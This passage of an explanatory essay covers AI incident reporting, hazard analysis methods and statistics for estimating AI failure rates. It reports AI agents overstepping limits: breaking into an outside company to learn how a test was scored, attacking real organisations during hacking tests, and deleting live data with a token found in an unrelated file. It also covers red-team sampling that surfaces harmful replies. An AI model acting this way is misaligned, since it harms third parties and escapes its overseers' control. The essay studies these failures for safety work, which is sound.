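NASA warns users not to read its counts as rates, because reporting is voluntary. In aviation, analysts can sometimes correct for this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, so an analyst could scale up the count and divide it by the number of flights to get a rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for the share of AI accidents that get reported. Wei and Heim also note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees, and that one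 group's reports often include details missing from another's.

The number of near misses per accident depends heavily on how the two are defined. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of Wei and Heim's work, gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. It also gives hospital figures in which 82% of safety events injure nobody and 18% cause minor injury, a ratio of less than five to one. Assessors shouldn't apply either ratio to AI, but both suggest that near misses would supply evidence much faster than accidents do.

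Aviation's separation of learning from punishment carries over well to AI. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both purposes are rare, because the threat of a fine discourages the people who know most from reporting. An engineer who notices that an agent got out of its test environment is in a similar position to a pilot who misread a chart. Protecting a whole company from punishment is a bigger concession, because an AI developer may profit from the shortcut that caused a near miss, whereas a pilot who reports an error is one of the people it could kill. The founder of the AI Incident Database credits much of aviation's safety record to the study of failures, but warns that AI differs in important ways. One difference is that a warning about an aircraft can stay useful for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months.

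### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations for US states and the EU. The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Three concern evidence: independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, and rules about which data developers must keep. The Hugging Face case shows why attribution matters, because the victim couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. Another recommendation is to trial safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. The last is that developers plan their fixes, that somebody checks them, and that the lessons reach the whole industry.

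Developers may object that a candid report could be used against them in lawsuits. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from a think tank, accepts that this makes them reluctant to report and suggests protecting them from liability that arises from taking part. It is unclear how much legal risk they face. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself. Merken and Scarcella think prosecutors could still argue that a company had recklessly allowed the access. A safe harbour on the aviation model looks like a reasonable compromise, if it covers the contents of the report and excludes deliberate violations. It should not cover the harm itself, or a company could escape liability for an accident by reporting it.

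A public incident report could reveal an unfixed security flaw, so the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. But other developers can't learn from reports that stay secret, just as United's warning in 1974 didn't help other airlines. California's emergency office must send the legislature a yearly report from January 2027, and New York's regulator must start publishing one in 2028. Developers also have an agreement to share vulnerabilities and threats among themselves, though Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of its use as unclear. Removing names, as NASA does, would hide a reporter's identity less well in AI than in aviation, which has thousands of airline pilots. Only a handful of companies could have trained a given frontier model, so readers could often guess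 which one was involved.

The most practical objection is overload. In Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, an automated filter flagged 9.2 million, which yielded only four serious incidents. If a law required a report on everything that looked suspicious, no state office could read them all, and another incident like the Hugging Face one might be missed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. The EU's code partly addresses the problem by letting developers give near-miss data in aggregate. A developer could report near misses involving outside systems individually and the rest as monthly totals by type. The totals would be nearly as useful for estimating rates and take much less time to read.

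### What a usable record contains

Matias and Zhang argue that disclosures will remain unreliable until there are standards for incident reports. Several groups have worked on such standards, including Dixon and Frase (2025), whose *AI Incidents* proposes a standard set of contents for mandatory reports. These contents would also inform voluntary reports and reports from the public. A record used to estimate accident risk needs at least the fields below. They are filled in for the furniture company's invented near miss, in which its agent tried to delete the customer records but could not because they were locked.

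| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | When somebody created the shortcut, when the agent tried the deletion, when staff noticed |
| Classification | Near miss, no attacker, nobody intended the deletion; version of the criteria used |
| System | Model and version, agent software, instructions, permissions |
| Harm | None; could have lost 40,000 customer records |
| What prevented harm | Another program had locked the records, by chance |
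| Cause | Shortcut in the test folder, excessive permissions, agent followed the shortcut |
| Evidence | Command log, with a note of anything missing |
| Related reports | Reference number of the supplier's report on the same event |
| Fix | Permissions narrowed; 100 repeat runs on a copy of the files |
| Exposure | 250 clean-up runs in the past year |

The entry about what prevented harm deserves more care than it usually gets. A lock that happened to be there is not a safeguard, because it may be gone next week. If a designed control had stopped the agent, the same near miss would be weak evidence that the control works.

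Press reports almost never give exposure figures, and usually only the developer or deployer can supply them. Companies where nothing went wrong also have to report them. Suppose a thousand companies each do 250 clean-up runs a year, and 20 of them have one deletion each. If only those 20 file records, an analyst will see 20 deletions in 5,000 runs, or one in 250. The other 980 companies did 245,000 runs without a deletion, and including them brings the rate down to one in 12,500.

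## Listing accidents that have not yet happened

Even complete records would cover only accidents and near misses that have already happened. A developer listing hazards from the public databases in early 2026 would be very unlikely to have included 700 agents jointly breaking into another company to learn how a test's scorer worked. The worst accidents are also the rarest, so a short history will contain few of them or none. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that no catastrophic loss of control over an AI system has happened yet, so there are no past cases to count. Some hazards also exist at only one company, such as the shortcut in the furniture company's test folder, which no database could have listed in advance.

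Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before it causes any. Engineers in older safety-critical industries do this routinely, but according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025), developers of machine learning products seldom do.

Suppose the furniture company wants a coding agent to maintain its shop software, and gives the agent's account write access to the live database. The agent tries each change on a test copy before applying it to the live database. A developer must approve any command that counts as risky under the company's rules, and a backup program copies the database every night.

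### Going through the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and works out how each could fail to do its job. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual steps. For each failure mode, the analyst describes the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10, then does the same for the cause and how likely it is to occur. A third score covers detection, where 10 means that the existing checks will almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team starts with the highest. These are invented entries for the furniture company:

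| Part | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Developer approves a harmful command without reading it | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 |
| Backup program | Stops running after a password change | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Agent | Writes wrong product descriptions | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |

FMEA is good at finding failures like the one in the backup row, which is easy to overlook until somebody needs the backup. Its scoring is less convincing. The backup failure and the wrong product descriptions tie at 192, although the first could close the business and the second is a nuisance. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), who studied the method in hospitals, object in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scores only put things in order. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying three scores gives a number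 with no clear meaning. If both severity scores rise by one point, the product descriptions score 256 and the backup failure scores 216.

The agent's row is also the hardest to fill in. The backup program has a manual describing what it should do, so the analyst can list departures from it fairly easily, but nobody has written down what the agent should do with every possible request. The analyst can always write "agent makes a wrong change", but that entry covers everything from a spelling mistake to the loss of the whole database, and it doesn't help identify a remedy.

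Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) traces the effects of one failure at a time, as Ericson (1999) observes. It therefore tends to miss accidents that need two failures at once and accidents in which nothing fails.

### Working backwards from the harm

A fault tree handles combinations better. The analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Here the top event is the permanent loss of the customer records, and it requires all three branches (AND):

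- A destructive command goes to the live database (OR)
  - 1: the agent mistakes the live database for the test copy
  - 2: the agent deletes data to get past an error
- The approval step does not stop the command (OR)
  - 3: the rules do not mark the command as risky
  - 4: the developer approves it without reading it
- No usable backup exists (OR)
  - 5: the backup program stopped running weeks ago
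  - 6: the backups share storage with the live data, and the command deletes both

Taking one numbered event from each branch gives eight combinations, such as 1, 4 and 5. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that bring about the top event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using them to decide which weaknesses to deal with first, and an analyst can later attach probabilities to them. In this tree, the combination of 2, 3 and 6 looks the most worrying. Events 3 and 6 depend on settings that may have been wrong for months, so a single command from the agent could complete the set. Something very similar happened at PocketOS, which recovered its data only because its hosting company had kept another copy.

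A fault tree covers only the ways its top event could happen. This one does not cover an agent that emails the records to a stranger or quietly gives 3,000 customers the wrong address. Each of those accidents needs its own tree, which someone must first think to draw. Even for the top event, the tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

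The tree has to stop at event 2 because nobody can divide the agent's model into parts with known ways of failing. If event 2 were a pump failure, the analyst could continue down to a worn seal or a blocked pipe. A repair may also fail to close a branch permanently. If the company blocks deletion commands, an agent still trying to clear the error might overwrite the records with blanks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

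### Looking for unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson) attributes these to unsafe interactions between the parts. In one well-known case, a spacecraft's software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface, according to slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces a lander crash of this kind to the legs, which vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration triggered a false touchdown signal, and the computer switched off the thrusters, which would have been the correct response on the ground.

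The analyst first lists the losses that the company wants to avoid. For the furniture company, these might be losing the customer records, exposing them to outsiders and being unable to take orders. The analyst then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard would be that the live records are wrong and no good copy exists.

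The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The developer gives the agent tasks and approvals, and the agent sends commands to the database. The database returns results and error messages to the agent, which writes a summary for the developer. The diagram already shows a weakness in this setup, which is that the developer learns about the database only through the agent.

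For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies them to the agent's command to change the live database.

| Type | Unsafe action | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not add a field that the new website requires | The website cannot save orders |
| Given when unsafe | The agent deletes a table that it has taken for a test copy | The company loses customer records |
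| Given too early or too late | The agent changes the records before the backup has finished | The only recent copy is unusable |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops halfway through moving customers to a new table | Some customers are missing from the website |

Finally, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, the reasons each unsafe action might happen. The agent might change the records too early because the backup program displays "success" as soon as it starts, and the agent thinks the backup has finished. Nothing has broken, so an FMEA would probably miss this accident. The remedy is to make the database refuse changes until the backup program confirms a complete copy.

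The same process is used to analyse commands given by people. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to coding agents inside an imagined AI company, and one unsafe action they list is ordering an agent to stop only after the harm has occurred. Staff may notice the problem in time but wait for someone to authorise the order, or the warning may sit in a queue.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use several tools. In its example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's medical appointment, and reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues. Reading a calendar and sending an email are both ordinary actions, and the hazard comes from combining them. The researchers turn such hazards into strict rules about which data may reach which tool, and want separate software to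 enforce them. They limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for an agent that can do almost anything.

Of the three methods, STPA seems the best suited to a part with no fixed specification, because the analyst has to say which actions would be unsafe and when, but not how the model produces them. Its weak point is that the analyst examines only the commands shown in the diagram. At PocketOS, the founder didn't know that the agent could delete live data, so a diagram drawn that morning would probably have shown no connection between the agent and the live storage, and so no command to examine.

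### Going through the aspects of the system

Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on what the analyst already has in mind. Their aspect-oriented hazard analysis works through a taxonomy of the characteristics of AI systems, instead of a list of known risks. It has four main categories:

- capabilities, or what the system can do
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in software or biology
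- affordances, the access and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, the parts of life or nature where harm would occur

Each category divides into groups, aspects, clusters of hazards and, finally, individual hazards. In PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, the project's web version, "programmatic tool use" falls under "environment interaction", which falls under capabilities, while "access control" falls under affordances. The lowest levels contain only examples, so the assessor has to supply the hazards that fit the system.

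Three exercises help with this. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor raises one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system and holds the others fixed. For the furniture company's agent, the assessor might leave its skill unchanged but suppose that a hurried developer gives it an administrator's account. It could then delete the backups and read the payroll. Next, the assessor supposes that the agent has its original access but more skill with tools. It might now write a small program inside the database that keeps changing records after the task has ended. Neither hazard appeared in the fault tree or the table of unsafe actions.

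The assessor also considers harm from both incompetence and competence. An agent might cause harm through incompetence by confusing the live database with the test copy, or through competence by skilfully working around a restriction to finish its task. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and they consider mixtures of the two especially revealing. The PocketOS agent was competent enough to find a working token in an unrelated file, but it guessed wrongly about what the deletion would affect.

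The last exercise is to examine aspects in pairs. For example, combining "access control" with "speed and scale" suggests an agent that changes 40,000 addresses before the developer has checked the first. Larger groups of aspects can matter too, but there are too many to go through, so the assessor relies on known threats and imagination.

The framework's designers accepted less detail about each hazard so that it could cover more of them. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* also acknowledges that the ready-made categories could anchor people's thinking, and that a thorough assessment takes much time and expertise. A small furniture company would probably do better to run the three exercises only on the few aspects that concern its database.

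### Whether two analyses find the same hazards

Nobody appears to have asked separate teams to list possible accidents for the same AI system and published how much their lists overlapped. The clearest evidence comes from an English hospital trust, where two teams each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' findings with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the types of failure involved in 13 of them. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which accounted for seven of the other nine.

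For AI, the nearest equivalent is a comparison by Rismani and colleagues, who applied FMEA and STPA to an image generator at three stages, from preparing the training data to use by artists. Each method produced 47 entries in total. Both revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late. Rismani and colleagues don't report how many entries the two lists had in common. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other.

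Carlucci and colleagues used three methods on their imagined AI company. Besides STPA, they used STECA, which checks whether a planned system of control is complete, and FRAM, which looks for harm from ordinary variation in people's work. With STECA, they found that companies' published safety frameworks describe some important actions without naming anyone to carry them out. With FRAM, they found that safeguards could weaken gradually as staff grant exceptions and remove alarms that never seem to catch anything. The lists differ partly because the researchers chose methods that would complement each other. They also expect that other analysts with the same sources would identify different hazards.

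Slides by Kim describe a more direct comparison, on an unmanned Japanese spacecraft. STPA found everything that a fault tree analysis had found, as well as design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. That is encouraging for STPA, but the spacecraft's parts had specifications, so the result may not carry over to advanced AI systems.

Language models can now draft these analyses, which makes it easy to produce several and compare them. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested models from five vendors, and the resulting analyses listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. That range reflects differences between the systems as well as between the models. The measured overlap between analyses also depends heavily on how one counts matches. The first comparison looked for identical identifiers, so it found no agreement when two models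 used different names for the same controller. The researchers then compared words, but comparing meanings raised the share of matched entries over that by another 43 to 61 percentage points.

One list is likely to miss a lot, so it makes sense for two teams to work separately and then merge their lists. They should then check the merged list against incident records. With that check, the hospital teams would have found their largest omission in an afternoon.

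### Signs of a poor analysis

A list with only familiar hazards suggests that the team mostly copied from existing lists instead of looking for hazards specific to its own system. To check, a reviewer can cross out every entry that already appears in the public databases. For the furniture company, this would remove deleted tables and leaked records, but probably not the backup that reports success too early.

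It is also a bad sign if every entry names a single part. Such a list will include "agent makes an error" and "backup fails" but miss combinations, such as an agent changing records while the backup is still running. These combinations should also include the people around the system. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code, however careful they are, may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code.

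The hardest fault to spot is a missing record of what the team left out, because readers can't tell whether the team rejected a missing hazard or never thought of it. The *STPA Handbook*, in advice reproduced by the Eclipse Foundation, recommends writing down any losses that the analysis deliberately excludes. Carlucci and colleagues go further and explain why they dropped two patterns. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other amounted to ordinary software quality management.

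Tetteh and colleagues build this record into their software, which creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model must either fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, and a reviewer can read and dispute the explanations. If the furniture company's agent can send six commands, the four types of unsafe action make 24 slots. Adding a seventh command creates four more slots to fill or explain.

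## Estimating a failure rate from tests and use

To decide which hazards to deal with first, an assessor needs to know, among other things, how often each failure happens. The unit matters because the same system can look safe when its failure rate is given per conversation and dangerous when it is given per year.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of ten million. A user who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a one in 10,000 chance of getting such advice that year, which may not worry them. If the service handles ten million conversations a day, its operator should expect about 365 cases a year.

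The chance of at least one case on a given day takes slightly more work. If p is the chance that one conversation goes wrong, the chance that it goes well is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of failure per use (p) is one in ten million and there are ten million uses a day (n), the chance of at least one failure in a day is about 63%. The average is one failure a day, but some days have two or three and about 37% have none.

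One use is harder to define for agents and long conversations. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer service model that resolves a billing dispute over several messages. The assessor has to decide where the task begins and ends, what the system remembers from the previous task, and whether passing the customer to a person counts as a failure. A clean-up run at the furniture company might involve 50 commands. If one command in 10,000 is destructive, about one run in 200 contains a destructive command, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking" if the law leaves companies to choose how they quantify risk. A company could easily do this by choosing the unit that gives the lower failure rate.

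### What a clean record proves

Suppose the furniture company's agent has done 250 clean-up runs without deleting any live records. Its true failure rate is almost certainly above zero, even though the observed rate is zero. The assessor can calculate how high the true rate could be before 250 runs without a failure became very unlikely. If the agent failed in 2% of runs, the chance of that result would be 0.98^250, or about 0.6%. If it failed in 1.2% of runs, the chance would be about 5%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff and call 1.2% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

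After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

The bound can be far above the true rate. If the agent fails once in 12,500 runs, the company would need 37,500 clean runs to show that the rate is that low, which would take 150 years at 250 runs a year. It could do the runs much faster on a copy of its files, but it would then have to argue that the copy resembles the real files.

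Once some failures have occurred, the assessor can use a Poisson interval instead. The Poisson distribution describes how a count of rare, independent events varies by chance around its average. If an agent causes three deletions a year on average, a year with one deletion or five would be ordinary. The 95% interval contains the averages that fit the observed count reasonably well. If the true average were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, and if it were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

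| Failures observed | 95% Poisson interval for the average | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Dividing both ends of this interval by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. With three failures, the upper end is about 14 times the lower end, however many runs there were.

Both methods assume independence, which AI systems often violate. Replies in one conversation share a history, and different conversations may share a faulty document or a software update. Zhao notes that 2,000 related replies can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same conversation. With 100 conversations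 of 20 replies each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 replies contain about as much information as 190 independent ones. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.6%, compared with 0.15% if all the replies were independent.

### What Anthropic's counts can support

Counts of real AI failures rarely come with a measure of exposure, such as the number of runs. Anthropic's July 2026 review of its hacking tests is an exception, with three incidents in 141,006 runs. That is about 2.1 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% Poisson interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2. This rate doesn't justify concluding that Claude breaks into a real company about once in every 47,000 runs.

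The three incidents involved six runs, but according to Anthropic, four of these were attempts at the same test and attacked the same organisation. Treating all six as independent would therefore give an interval that is too narrow. Counting incidents instead of runs helps, but all three incidents occurred in tests from one partner, after one misunderstanding about internet access. A strict analyst might count them as a single event, which gives a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 runs, with an interval of 0.02 to 4.

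The number of runs in which a break-in was possible is also uncertain. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but some of those runs may not have had it. A model with no connection cannot break into a real company, so a run without one is not evidence that the model would hold back if it could. If only one run in a hundred had live access, the rate among those runs would be about 210 per 100,000.

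The search also did not find every incident. Anthropic now knows of four, but the fourth was not among the 141,006 runs, so dividing four by that number would be wrong. Dividing four by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives one incident per 120 million transcripts. That rate is about 2,600 times lower than July's, even though the models had done nothing differently, because the larger collection included training records and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

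Even a perfect count would reflect unusual conditions. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products. The company found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July incidents, and those in the automatic mode of its coding tool would have blocked two. The models were also told to attack something, and each run that led to an incident took 10 to 34 hours of active work, unlike an ordinary chat. These differences suggest a lower rate in ordinary use, although ordinary agents often have internet access on purpose.

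The agents in AISI's test did too, and 8% of its 122 runs included actions against real people or organisations, about 1,900 times Anthropic's July rate per run. Part of the gap is because AISI counted some less serious actions. Either figure would be a very poor estimate of how often agents attack outsiders in most other settings.

### Asking the same question many times

A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely 99 times and dangerously once. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In most safety tests, the model gets each question only once or a few times, so the tests can easily miss rare dangerous answers.

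Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared the two approaches on four models, using about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk. With three replies per prompt, the models had average safety scores between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With 100 replies per prompt at the lowest temperature, every model had fewer prompts with a clean record. The size of the gap between two of the models depended heavily on which replies counted as failures:

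| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful replies and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The above and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Each percentage comes from 9,000 replies to only 90 prompts. More replies to the same prompts are little help in predicting how the models would handle other prompts. Broadwater also treats the replies as independent, but acknowledges that any correlation between them would make the uncertainty look too small.

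In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and collected 10,000 replies to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 tries, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For the safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. These requests would be misuse in real life, but the same statistics apply to accidents. The researchers also measured how often two of the models invented facts or flattered the user in reply to innocent but leading questions.

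Collecting 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, so they also tried importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. In the formula, k is the number of replies sampled, q(x) is the chance that the unsafe version gives reply x, p(x) is the chance that the original gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't:

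estimated rate = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all k replies

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time. Each appearance then counts as 0.0001 of a failure. In 1,000 samples the reply appears about 200 times, which gives the correct estimate of 0.002%. Sampling the original model 1,000 times would most likely have produced no failures. The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

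Angell and colleagues also used another model to reword the requests in ways that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. In one case, the model Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original request but a 19% chance of giving one to a reworded version. Real users will phrase requests differently, so even a precise failure rate for one wording may not hold in use.

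### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

Repeated sampling can reveal rare answers to questions the tester has thought of, but it can miss failures that only rare questions trigger. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. They chose outputs that occur for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion randomly generated inputs, and found the true rates by running each model more than four billion times on each kind of input. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, usually too few for the output to appear even once. Importance sampling did best, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in 2026, applies another method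 based on internal activity in the same setting.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a different approach on commercial models. A small test may contain no failures, but some questions come closer to causing one than others. The researchers measured each question's probability of producing the bad behaviour, and how the highest probability rises as the number of questions grows.

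In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has a one in 10^6 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10^4 chance. Asking ten times as many questions cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If that pattern continues, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have about a one in 60 chance of producing a dangerous answer, compared with one in 10,000 for the worst of the 1,000 tested.

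The formal version comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the share S of questions that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n questions.

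To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though these questions don't test whether it would actually do so.

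With an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten, a developer can judge whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week or the first decade. But to save money, most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular dangerous sentence, and a model can express the same information in many other ways. Angell and colleagues partly address this by estimating the chance of any harmful reply. They split 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a larger set that stood in for later use, and their method predicted the worst cases in the larger set well from the test set.

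The more serious limitation is that the test questions must come from the same population as the questions in real use, an assumption Jones and colleagues state. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast comes out too low. For example, testing the furniture company's agent on a thousand requests to tidy folders without shortcuts would not show what it does when it encounters a shortcut. The same paper reports that developers can train models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which might be useful even if the failures become no rarer.

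Other recent methods concentrate testing on inputs that are likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes one that learns which inputs these are and samples them more often. For models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 tries, the method estimates the failure rate with a typical error of about 1% of that rate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages, without access to the model's internals. Each stage keeps the prompts that produce the worst behaviour and generates similar ones for the next. If three stages each keep the worst 10%, and 20% of the resulting prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models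 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. But their prompts were strings of word fragments generated by a mathematical procedure, and they warn that the results do not estimate real-world frequencies.

### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

Accident data is better for driverless cars than for other AI systems, because companies know how many miles the cars have driven and report crashes to the US road safety regulator. The cars' crash rate can also be compared with that of human drivers.

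In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company's self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires nearly a hundred deaths.

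Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January that year. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the data on its crashes from reports to the regulator. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% interval, 87% to 99%).

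The comparison provides very little evidence about deaths. At the national average rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound would have been 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human average. Cars that injure far fewer people probably also kill fewer, but that inference is uncertain because many deaths happen at high speed and most of these miles were on city streets. The fleet has since driven much further, so the bound should be tighter by now.

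Software agents are much harder to assess in this way. Office work has no agreed unit equivalent to the mile in driving, and few companies know how often their own employees delete the wrong records.

### Why a test score is not a failure rate

Many tests aren't meant to measure a failure rate. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately uses difficult or suspicious cases, from testing to decide whether a system is reliable enough, which should resemble normal use. In a classic study of large IBM programs, about a third of the known faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A team could therefore fix many faults and barely improve reliability.

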